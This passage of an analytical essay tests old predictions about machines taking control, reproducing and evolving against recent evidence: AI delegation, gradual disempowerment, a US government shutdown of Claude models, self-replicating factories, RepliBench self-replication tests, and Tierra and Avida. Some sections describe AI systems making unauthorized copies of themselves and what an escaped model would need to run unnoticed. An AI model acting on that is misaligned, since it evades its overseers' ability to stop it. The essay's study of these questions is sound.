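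Experienced users seem to supervise no less than newcomers, but they approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt more once the work is under way. In Anthropic's usage data from before the change, newcomers approved actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newcomers.

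In many offices people keep the final decision, but software determines what they see. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the business executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist and a credit officer with a risk score. Each approves the outcome after the system has ranked the options. Influence has passed to the system, but this is hard to measure because the records show only that a person signed. The change isn't always a loss, since recruiters also relied on shortlists when junior colleagues drew them up. Bader cites figures from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, that put the share of firms using AI at 8.7 percent in 2023 and 20.2 percent in 2025, so most firms in those countries still had no such system.

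Consumers are more cautious with their own money. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) covers a consultancy's survey in which one in ten consumers trusted an agent to complete purchases without their approval.

There is little evidence about which decisions governments and armed forces have handed to machines. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, notes that the US military and intelligence agencies use models based largely on those of the biggest AI companies, but that does not show what officers have delegated to them. The best-documented case involves attackers. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, reports that a group Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 companies and government bodies in 2025. Anthropic estimated that the agent carried out 80 to 90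 percent of the tactical work, while human operators stepped in at four to six decision points in each cycle. Because the operators kept the choices that mattered most to them, the case looks more like Kaczynski's elite, a few people in command of a large system of machines, than like machines in control.

### Personal decisions

People also hand over decisions about their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or their value judgments or actions do not fit their own values. By this definition, a person who lets an AI decide whether they should leave their spouse might be disempowered, while one who asks it to debug a program is not.

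A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They used AI models to rate the conversations on a four-level scale, and more than 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of a human rater's. The most serious form of each problem was rare. Severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality, as when the model confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Users handed over many decisions and actions across their lives in somewhere from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent in software development.

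Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner. The model wrote messages and instructions on when to send them, and the users appeared to send the messages word for word. A few later wrote that "it wasn't me". In 0.018 percent of conversations, there were signs that a user had actually acted against their own values. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 18,000 such conversations daily. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message seldom return to tell the chatbot.

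These cases fit Kaczynski's conclusion better than his reasoning. He thought people would defer to machines because machines get better results, but nobody has shown that a model writes better love letters than its user, or that its advice on whom to leave is better than the user's own judgment. Users may just want reassurance. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Training models on such ratings may encourage deference whether or not the advice is good. Conversations with this potential became more common among those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, but the rise could reflect a change in who submits ratings.

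### What happens when someone switches AI off

Kaczynski's last step is the easiest to test, because governments and companies do sometimes withdraw AI systems. When they do, people lose the difference between what they could do with the system and what they can do with the best remaining alternative. That alternative is usually another model, but Kaczynski was writing about the loss of all models, which would force people to fall back on human work. Nobody has tried that, so the loss in every real case is smaller than the one he had in mind.

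The largest case began on 12 June 2026, when the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials feared that users could bypass the models' safeguards. The order applied both inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, and the company began restoring access the next day.

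The order shows that officials can take a leading company's most capable models out of use at short notice. Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, described the controls as "unprecedented", so the power was new in practice. The case is a weak test of dependence, though, because customers could switch to a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover. The Foreign Policy in Focus commentary points out that defenders still lost a tool that had already found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities.

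The end of the ban gives Kaczynski some support. The commentary argues that the government could not sustain the ban while similar models remained available, so competition made restraint pointless. But the government also got the safeguards it had asked for. Its control over AI companies then seems to have increased in 2026, whereas Kaczynski's "drift" would lead one to expect less official control as models improve. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

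Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for evading censorship rose, so some of them probably regained access. Their larger follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. People had not become dependent on ChatGPT by then, but it was only four months old and could not carry out long tasks, so a ban today would probably disrupt work much more.

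Users sometimes resist losing a model for personal reasons. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warm manner, with GPT-5. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, but it removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. The protesters had lost a favorite companion or writing partner, and no institution relied on GPT-4o's decisions, so the episode is evidence about users' affection for a model more than about control over decisions.

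The clearest examples of deep dependence on machines are outages of older technology. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), described a week in which failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and Apple. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. These were mostly failures of ordinary networks and software that airlines and banks had needed long before chatbots. If institutions come to rely on AI as much as they rely on those networks, an AI outage could stop work just as suddenly. The groundings caused delay and expense, but flights resumed, so the harm was far less than "suicide".

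Voters can also refuse to let the system grow. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The opponents mostly objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, and few seem to have been voting on who should make society's decisions. A town that blocks a data center can keep using AI that runs elsewhere. The votes show that people can still slow the spread of the machines, at least locally, but none of these towns gave up anything it already used.

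Firms can take decisions back without switching anything off. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026), Taryn Plumb reported two VentureBeat surveys of companies that use autonomous agents. In July, 75 percent said they let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to do so within a year. In August, 56 percent said so. The surveys were only a month apart and the question combined current practice with plans, so much of the fall may consist of dropped plans. Still, a one-way drift toward autonomy would have produced a rise. These companies seem to reduce their agents' autonomy when they lose confidence in it.

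### Losing influence without a takeover

In late November 2026, AI company leaders argued in public over whether people should ever deliberately hand control of decisions to AI. In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decisions to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping humans in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favored surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.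 Axios stood by its report.

The argument for handing over some decisions is serious. If a machine makes a medical decision better than any doctor, keeping a human in charge will lead to avoidable deaths. But people cannot yet verify what an AI system would do with lasting power, and a mistake might be impossible to correct. Many people would also want to govern themselves even if a machine could do it better. Amodei's distinction resolves part of this, because people can accept a self-driving car without accepting a machine government. It doesn't resolve the problem Kaczynski described. He expected people to hand over tasks one at a time, each for a good reason, until those who formally governed had little left to decide, even though no one had handed over government itself.

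*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), makes the related argument that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In their summary of the argument, Sharma and colleagues write that as AI does more of this work, people lose their place in these systems and with it their ability to keep the systems in line with human values. Two of Sharma's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

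Kaczynski thought people would lose control because they could no longer understand the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if they understood everything, because institutions would no longer have to listen to them. States that live on oil revenue are a rough precedent. Many need little tax from their citizens and give them little say in government, although Norway is a clear exception.

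The main objection is that people don't need to be useful to have influence. Pensioners do no paid work, but they own property and vote, and governments court them. If AI systems are aligned, meaning that they do what benefits the people they serve, everyone could have a tireless, expert representative. Such a system would warn its user if ordinary people were losing influence and help them organize to keep it. On this view, gradual disempowerment would happen only if AI failed to serve people, which is a more familiar problem.

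The objection is good, but it assumes that institutions will keep respecting people's property and votes after they stop needing those people. Competition can also produce results that nobody wants. A company may prefer to keep people in its important jobs but replace them anyway, because its rivals have done so and it would otherwise go bankrupt. A good adviser can explain this trap to each person in it, but getting out requires an agreement that binds everyone, including the companies and governments that gain from the trap. So the disagreement is largely about whether AI would help people make and enforce such agreements faster than it weakened their bargaining position. Norway had a working democracy before it found oil, which suggests that already having strong institutions makes a difference.

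Estep also suggests how decisions could pass to machines that have no goals of their own. Theorists of AI risk have long argued that a machine with almost any fixed goal would try to preserve itself, improve itself and acquire resources. In Estep's view, today's models mostly pursue their users' goals, but the companies that run them do these things on their behalf by guarding the weights against theft, training more capable versions and raising money for chips and power. This describes the companies well, but they preserve their businesses rather than any particular model, as users of GPT-4o found when OpenAI withdrew it. A company that readily retires individual models still controls them, but it would find retiring the whole line much harder because its business depends on it.

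### Verdicts

Kaczynski's claim that people will hand over decisions step by step until they cannot take them back is *partly borne out*. People are handing over decisions, and programmers are doing so for the reason he gave. But there is no documented case of an institution trying and failing to take its decisions back from AI, and some firms have become more reluctant to let agents act alone. His third step, in which people can no longer make the decisions that keep society running, has not happened. The verdict would change if a government or large company spent several years trying to withdraw an AI system and had to give up.

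He deserves little credit for predicting that an elite would control the large machines, since he wrote that this was already so in 1995. He also predicted that most people would become superfluous, which is *not borne out so far*. He set dates only for some broader forecasts, including that individuals would depend more than ever on large organizations within 40 to 100 years. That period ends between 2035 and 2095, so these forecasts are *not yet due*.

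Butler's claim that people come to depend on machines and cannot give them up is also *partly borne out*. It holds for the networks behind flights and payments, but users of any one AI model have so far managed without it, usually by switching to another. Substitutes reduce people's dependence on any single model or company, but not on AI as a whole. That broader dependence could therefore grow for years without any outage revealing it.

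Turing's prediction that machines will take control has not come true so far. In June 2026, a government department switched off two of the world's most capable models by sending a letter.

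## Do machines now reproduce themselves?

That letter worked because people own the data centers and decide which models run in them. Machines that could build, power and copy themselves would be much harder to stop. Early writers imagined this in two ways. In one, a single machine builds a complete copy of itself, as a bacterium does. In the other, which Butler set out in *Erewhon*, no machine copies itself, but machines as a group produce more machines. Computers have since made it possible to copy a machine's software without building hardware, which few early writers considered separately.

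### A factory that copies itself

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. Skeptics had argued that this was impossible because the machine would have to contain a full description of itself, including a description of that description, and so on forever. Von Neumann's imagined machine, described in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), sits in a "sea" of spare parts and carries its instructions on a tape. It follows the tape to build a second machine, then copies the tape into it. Because the machine copies the tape without interpreting it, the tape needs no description of itself. *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (Ellery) points out that living cells also use DNA both as instructions to follow and as information to copy.

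Von Neumann also saw that self-reproduction becomes trivial if enough of the machine is supplied ready-made. The NASA volume gives the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished. The first robot "reproduces", but someone else has done nearly all the work. A better question is how much of itself a machine can supply, a share that engineers call closure.

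Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, said in a 1979 speech that a self-copying factory could be developed in "a decade or so". According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the attraction was speed. A NASA working group had estimated that an ordinary 100-ton plant on the Moon would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while one that first multiplied itself would need less than 20. In the summer of 1980, a team of four worked out a design for such a factory.

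Their design began with a 100-ton "seed" factory. It would spend a year unpacking itself on the Moon, then use sunlight and lunar soil to make 100 tons of machinery a year, enough for one copy of itself. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, assumed an average part weight of 0.1 kilograms. The seed would therefore contain about a million parts, perhaps a thousand each of a thousand kinds, and its casting robot would have to shape one about every 30 seconds, all year.

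If a copy has mass *M*, and a mass *m* of it has to come from outside, then

closure = 1 − m/M

Earlier studies of space factories had estimated closure at 90 to 96 percent, although those factories were not meant to copy themselves. Engineers called the missing 4 to 10 percent "vitamin parts", after the nutrients a body needs but cannot make. These parts included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

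At those rates, each copy of the seed would need 4 to 10 tons of parts from Earth, which a rocket could deliver. But if every factory makes one copy a year, there will be 512 factories after nine years, and the ninth year alone will require between 1,024 and 2,560 tons of vitamin parts. Even if only 4 percent of each factory has to come from Earth, the factories can multiply only as fast as those parts arrive, so the people supplying them could stop the growth by canceling shipments.

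Closure also requires the factory to generate its own energy and direct its own work. If people on Earth steer the robots by radio, the factory lacks what the study calls information closure, even if it makes all its own parts.

### Why the last few percent are the hardest

Rare materials are one obstacle. Let *R* be the kilograms of soil that a factory has to process for each kilogram of machinery it makes. For any one element,

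R = O / (E × I)

where *O* is the element's share of the machinery, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the factory manages to extract, which the NASA team took to be 0.93. Aluminum makes up 6.8 percent of the soil on the Moon's dark plains. If the machinery is 30 percent aluminum, an invented figure, then *R* is about 5. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million. If the machinery is 1 percent copper, also invented, then *R* is about 750. A factory that imports its copper can skip nearly all of that digging and still reach 99 percent closure.

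The team's own estimates follow the same pattern. In every case it tried, the factory needed to process between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery to pass 90 percent closure. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for one that used the same mix of 84 elements as American industry. A 100-ton copy would therefore require 4,500 tons of soil in the first case and almost 300,000 tons in the second.

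Parts cause a similar problem, because a machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose that the equipment needed to make each kind of part adds, on average, *a* new kinds to the list. A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds then needs 1,000 / (1 − *a*) in total, which is 2,000 if *a* is 0.5 and 10,000 if *a* is 0.9. If *a* reaches 1, the list never ends. The list can end, since the machines in industrial economies together make all of those economies' machines, but nobody knows the smallest set of machines that could do this. The NASA team never proved that its factory could make all its own parts, and just listing them would have taken tens of thousands of hours of work.

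Electronics combine both difficulties. The 1980 design set aside just 7 tons for the equipment that would make them. Ellery wrote in 2016 that a modern chip plant cost about 10 billion dollars and used around 30 different physical and chemical processes. He judged such a plant "totally infeasible" as part of a self-replicating system. He still concluded that self-replicating machines are feasible, but only if they use simpler devices, such as vacuum tubes, instead of modern computers. This trade-off matters for the fear that intelligent machines will breed, because a machine simple enough to copy itself would be far too simple to run today's AI.

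The supply chain behind a single AI chip shows how large the gap is. Nvidia, an American company, designs its leading AI chips with software from other American firms. TSMC, which employs more than 80,000 people, makes most of them in Taiwan. Its most advanced machines come from ASML in the Netherlands, which buys from about 5,000 suppliers. ASML's newest model, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, weighs about 150 tons, more than NASA's entire factory. Its mirrors and laser come from Germany. The chip's memory comes mostly from South Korea, and many of the chemicals come from Japan. Producers melt the silicon in crucibles lined with very pure quartz, mostly from mines around one small town in North Carolina. When a hurricane closed those mines for a couple of weeks in 2024, people had to repair roads and power lines before the mines could reopen.

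### What machines have copied since 1980

NASA's new leadership declined to fund the lunar factory after Frosch left in 1981. It was not built within his "decade or so", but that is weak evidence about whether engineers could have built it. The most serious later attempt was much cheaper. RepRap, a project that began at the University of Bath in England, aimed to design a 3D printer that prints its own plastic parts. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009) describes how Sells assembled a set of these parts into a working printer, which then made one of its own parts.

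The printer had made 48 percent of the parts in its copy, not counting screws and other fasteners. Sells thought that a revised design could soon reach 67 percent, and that new tools for printing resin, flexible plastic and conductive metal could raise the figure to 94 percent. He expected that printers would not be able to make the motors, the cables and some of the electronics until the far future. His percentages count parts, whereas NASA's measured mass, so the two are not directly comparable. Either measure can make a machine look more independent than it is, because a chip that the machine cannot make counts as only one part and weighs almost nothing.

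The motor, one item on Sells's list, now looks less distant. *3D-printing platform rapidly produces complex electric machines* (MIT News, February 2026) reports that researchers printed an electric motor from five materials in about three hours, using an estimated 50 cents' worth of material. The motor moves in a straight line, and the researchers had to magnetize it after printing. They have yet to print the rotating kind that most machines use. Ellery considers motors the key to self-replication because pumps, drills, lathes and robot arms all depend on them, so printing one is progress toward closure, although it doesn't help with making the electronics.

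RepRap printers multiplied to about 4,500 in two and a half years, according to Jones, Haufe and colleagues in *RepRap* (2011). But hardly any owners used them to print other printers, according to Hackaday's *Getting It Right By Getting It Wrong* (2016), because mass-produced ones cost much less. This is a problem for the single-machine prediction even where the engineering works. A machine that makes all its own parts has to make every kind of part well, and a group of specialized factories can usually make the same things for less. On Earth, where such factories already exist, people have little reason to want a machine that copies itself.

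Robots that assemble other robots look more like reproducing machines than printers do, but they make a smaller share of their own parts. In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc announced a plant near Mount Fuji where robots would make other robots. Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported that it planned for 100 supervisory staff, and for fewer than a tenth of the usual workforce once the plant had grown. Fanuc's robots still help to build robots in that area today. Humanoid robots may soon do such work too. In February 2025 the American company Apptronik and the manufacturer Jabil announced that they would test Apptronik's humanoids in Jabil's factories, where the robots might eventually help to build more of their own kind. A month later Figure, another American company, announced a plant for up to 12,000 humanoids a year and said that its own robots would work on the line. In all these plants the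 robots assemble motors, gears and chips made elsewhere, so they are closer to the robot with the fuse than to the lunar factory.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave a more frightening version of the single-machine idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), warning that microscopic machines might copy themselves until they had consumed all life on Earth. Nobody has built such a machine. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing at that scale would not need free-living replicators, but noted that someone might still build them deliberately.

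### Machines that make other machines

Butler anticipates the objection that machines cannot reproduce because people have to make them. In *The Machines*, he answers that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. He also considers the objection that machines do not make their own kind, since no thimble ever made a thimble. He replies that most ants and bees never breed either, but leave breeding to a few members of the colony. Similarly, each part of a steam engine has "its own special breeders", and other machines and people put the parts together.

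The inventors of RepRap started from this argument. Jones and colleagues quote Butler's passage on the clover and compare people to the bee. People assemble the printer's copies and get household goods in return, as the bee gets nectar. Jones and colleagues add that almost every living species depends on others, apart from a few microbes that live in rock, so it is odd to require machines to be completely independent. The NASA team similarly described an industrialized nation as a self-replicating "organism" of humans and machines.

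Butler's point that people can count as part of the machines' reproductive system is fair as biology, but it makes his prediction too easy to meet. By that standard, machines were already reproducing in 1872, and so was everything else people manufactured. The prediction becomes testable if it means that people will do less and less of the work. Butler expected this, since he thought the system might become far simpler and better organized, perhaps in twenty thousand years.

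People now do a much smaller share of the work in factories. Companies installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 and had more than 4.6 million in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics. In an advanced chip plant, vehicles on overhead tracks carry silicon wafers between machines, and people seldom touch the wafers. Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer, planned to have humanoid robots working in early 2026 at a Houston plant that builds servers for Nvidia's AI chips. But these industries still employ many people to design, install and repair the equipment, and to decide what it should make.

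AI now also helps design the chips it runs on. Since 2020 Google has used an AI system to arrange the components on several generations of its AI chips, although some chip designers dispute that it outperforms conventional software. A clearer case is AlphaEvolve, a program that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to code and keeps those that score best. One of its proposals simplified a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip. Another sped up by 23 percent a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut total training time by 1 percent. Gemini thus measurably helped to produce its successors, though the saving was small and engineers checked the changes.

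The companies' figures for code are much larger. Google reported in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and a year later that the share was nearly half. Engineers reviewed the code in both cases. In October 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote about 90 percent of the code for most teams at Anthropic. These shares have probably risen since, because the models have improved so much.

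The share of code that a model writes isn't the same as its share of the work. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, they estimated that they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, it found that research is harder to hand over than code.

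If a company's AI writes 90 percent of its code, the remaining 10 percent may resemble the vitamin parts, a small but essential share that includes the hardest work. People also still choose the goals of each new model, pay for its training and decide whether to release it. However, the NASA team expected computers to take over managing factories gradually, and AI has begun to do roughly that. Of the three kinds of closure, AI has done most for information and much less for matter and energy, because writing the software for a chip plant does not produce the mirrors or the quartz.

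### Copying a model

Von Neumann's machine copied its tape and also built the body that would read it. Copying software is like copying only the tape, which is the easy half. By 1981, as Freitas and Zachary noted, people had written self-copying programs in many programming languages, and in 1988 the Morris worm spread itself to thousands of computers within a day. Those programs copied themselves without understanding anything. Whether such copies can also evolve is a separate question.

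People can easily copy an AI model. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up roughly 700 gigabytes. A one-gigabit internet connection can transfer them in about an hour and a half. The leading American companies keep their best models' weights secret, so copying those models would require getting past the companies' security.

To copy itself without help, a model has to do considerably more than transfer a file. In April 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that test the separate abilities involved. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 when only the hardest version of each task counted. The institute concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. In December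 2025 it reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent.

The tests examine abilities one at a time and in simplified settings, while a real attempt would have to get through every stage, so a score of 60 percent doesn't mean that a model would escape and multiply three times out of five. If a model independently passed each of four stages 60 percent of the time, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. But a model can often try again after a failure, and a current model would probably score higher than those of 2025. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) write in *Reply to Boudry* that tests have also shown AI systems making unauthorized copies of themselves.

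A copied file does nothing until a computer runs it. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 doesn't fit in the memory of any single AI chip. It typically runs on a server with eight of the larger chips, which can draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as several homes. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, a plausible price, the server costs about $175,000 a year. An independent model would have to earn or steal that money, or run unnoticed on someone else's hardware. The Morris worm didn't have this problem because it was tiny and ran on the ordinary computers of its day. Smaller AI models can already run on a laptop, though they are less capable. The amount of hardware needed for any given level of ability has been falling, so the size of models protects people less each year.

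Butler would probably have compared the data center to the bumblebee that pollinates clover, and a biologist might compare the model to a virus, which also reproduces with machinery it did not build. Both comparisons are reasonable, because a digital copy doesn't need to make its own chips when the world already contains millions of them. The important difference is the host's ability to refuse. A bee cannot decide to stop pollinating, and an infected cell has little defense against a virus, but the owner of a data center can delete a file or turn off the power, provided that someone notices the copy and wants it gone.

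### Verdicts

The prediction that a single machine will build a complete copy of itself is *not borne out so far*. No machine has come close to making all its own parts from raw materials, and the electronics in today's machines are harder to make than those of 1980. Frosch's forecast that self-copying machines would take a decade or so was wrong, though nobody funded an attempt. A robot that made its own motors would be a notable step, but the verdict would change only if a machine also made its own chips or worked without any.

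Butler's claim that machines will reproduce collectively is *partly borne out*. Machines do much more of the work of making machines than they did in his day, and AI now helps write the code and design the chips for its successors. He was right that a group of specialized machines would matter more than a single machine that copies itself, as the RepRap printers later showed. But people still run every stage of the process, and a chip plant would soon stop without its engineers.

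Digital self-reproduction is also *partly borne out*. AI systems have copied themselves in tests, but nobody has documented one that kept its copies running for long without people providing the hardware and paying the bills. Eliot's narrator expected machines to become self-sufficient at the same stage as they began to reproduce, but AI models have begun to reproduce before becoming self-sufficient.

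## Has digital evolution become open-ended?

Machines that copy themselves do not necessarily evolve, and those that do may soon stop improving. To become something their designers never planned, machines would have to keep producing new kinds of adaptation. Researchers call this open-ended evolution, and life on Earth has done it for billions of years. In 1991 Farmer and Belin predicted that artificial organisms would do it too.

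### What Farmer and Belin expected

"Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution" (1991) predicted that "a new class of organisms" would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years. People would design the first ones, which might be computer programs, robots or genetically engineered creatures. The organisms would then reproduce, evolve into something other than their initial form, and be "alive" under any reasonable definition of the word. The predicted period runs from about 2041 to 2091, so it is too early to call the forecast a failure.

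Farmer and Belin also expected the new organisms to evolve extremely fast, because their reproduction would be partly under conscious control. A giraffe cannot pass on a neck it has stretched, but if it understood its own genes, it could decide that its young needed longer necks and edit the genes. Farmer and Belin called this "Lamarckian", after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that parents pass on traits they acquire during life. They thought people would do the editing at first, for commercial purposes, much as engineers revise the blueprints of cars. Later, more intelligent organisms would edit themselves.

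The main obstacle was that programs are brittle. Computer viruses already had most of the properties of life that Farmer and Belin listed, but a random change to a virus almost always destroyed it. Viruses evolved mainly because programmers rewrote them. Farmer and Belin thought that making self-copying programs robust enough to evolve was "probably the central problem" of the field.

Farmer and Belin were less worried about hardware. They estimated that the brain has 10 billion neurons, each switching at about 100 bits per second, or 10¹² bits per second in all, and expected computers to match it by about 2025. A single AI chip now performs roughly 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. They warned that their figure for the brain might be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but even then one chip would be about enough. Computers therefore became powerful enough by the date they predicted, and the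 remaining question is whether the software has kept up.

### Tierra, a world of self-copying programs

Thomas Ray, an ecologist who had worked in the rain forests of Costa Rica, took up the problem in late 1989. According to Steven Levy's *Artificial Life* (1992), Farmer and his colleague Chris Langton advised Ray to run his organisms on an imaginary computer simulated inside a real one, so that the organisms could not infect other machines. The two men also warned him not to expect much, because most mutations would break the programs.

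*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a system Ray built. Its programming language has only 32 instructions, and a mutation turns one valid instruction into another. To jump to another part of its code, a Tierra program searches nearby memory for a matching pattern, much as one protein finds another by its shape. An ordinary program jumps to an exact address, which a mutation can easily ruin.

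Ray started each run of Tierra with one self-copying program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor", in a memory that holds 60,000 instructions. The program measures its own length, reserves a block of memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time and releases the copy as a new organism. All the organisms take turns on the processor. Tierra introduces a random error about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and other random errors occur anywhere in memory at a lower rate. When the memory is about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper begins to delete organisms, mostly old ones and those that make many errors. Programs became common if they copied themselves quickly and avoided the reaper. Ray set no separate measure of fitness.

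Parasites appeared within a few million executed instructions. The ancestor marks its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If a mutation changes the first pattern to 1110, the program treats it as the end marker, measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those. The offspring therefore has no copying routine. But Tierra lets organisms run one another's code, although they cannot overwrite it, so the offspring uses a neighbor's copying routine. Because the offspring is so short, it reproduces faster than its host.

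The parasites could not take over, because they could not reproduce without hosts. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, like those of predators and prey. Hosts of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted the parasites, followed by parasites of 51 instructions that overcame the resistance. Later, "hyper-parasites" used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves and drove the parasites to extinction. Some of their descendants could reproduce only in groups, and cheaters of 27 instructions exploited the groups. Ray had designed none of this. In a separate test without mutation, he started with 20 sizes of host, of which 8 survived without parasites and 15 survived when he added a parasite.

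Ray's system eventually stopped producing novelty. In his longest runs, which gave neither large nor small organisms an advantage, their lengths stayed near 80 instructions for hundreds of millions of steps or more. They then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million steps and remained in that range.

Longer organisms are not necessarily more complex, since some of the extra code may do nothing. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured complexity by asking how many other programs would behave in the same way. In simplified form, an organism's complexity is

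C = ℓ − log₃₂ *n*

where *ℓ* is its length in instructions and *n* is the number of programs of that length that behave identically. If 32²⁰ programs of 80 instructions behave alike, their complexity is 80 − 20, or 60. Useless code adds as much to the logarithm as to the length, so it adds nothing to *C*.

Standish found that organisms grew from 80 to 526 instructions over a run of 6 billion steps without becoming more complex. The ancestor had a complexity of about 70, while a much later organism of 397 instructions had about 34. A common explanation is that the programs quickly exhausted the possibilities of a simple environment. Standish also allowed that complexity might take longer than 6 billion steps to build up.

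In 1993 Ray joined a laboratory in Kyoto to build a new version of his system that would "break the Cambrian barrier", as an article from the California Academy of Sciences put it, referring to the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. His team tried to use the internet as a richer environment and kept multicellular organisms from reverting to single cells, but Standish reports that they did not achieve the growth in complexity they wanted.

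### Avida and the need for useful steps

Avida, a similar system, rewards programs for tasks other than copying themselves. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues gave programs extra processor time for performing any of nine logical operations. The easiest doubled a program's processor time and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of zeros and ones and marks every position where they agree.

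Programs that could perform EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues then ran 50 more populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None evolved it, even though they produced more variants on average. In the successful populations, EQU was built largely from code that had already been useful for simpler operations. In one of these populations, a mutation cut an organism's fitness by more than half, and the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared.

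The experiment is good evidence that random mutation and selection can build complicated abilities when the intermediate steps are useful. But in Avida, the researchers provided those steps by choosing which operations to reward. A program that already performs all nine operations can improve only by copying itself more efficiently. Rewarding more operations would postpone this limit, but someone would have to keep adding them.

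### How researchers measure open-endedness

Researchers still don't agree on a definition of open-ended evolution, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025). The best-known test, which Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed in 1998, tracks the "evolutionary activity" of each species or trait. Activity builds up for as long as the trait persists, after subtracting what could have persisted without being useful. As *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) explains, a system passes if two things are true:

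- New activity never stops, so useful new traits keep appearing.
- Either the number of traits or their average accumulated activity grows without limit.

*An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Tierra and Echo, two well-known simulations, both fail this test. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) notes that most artificial evolutionary systems still reach a plateau in complexity.

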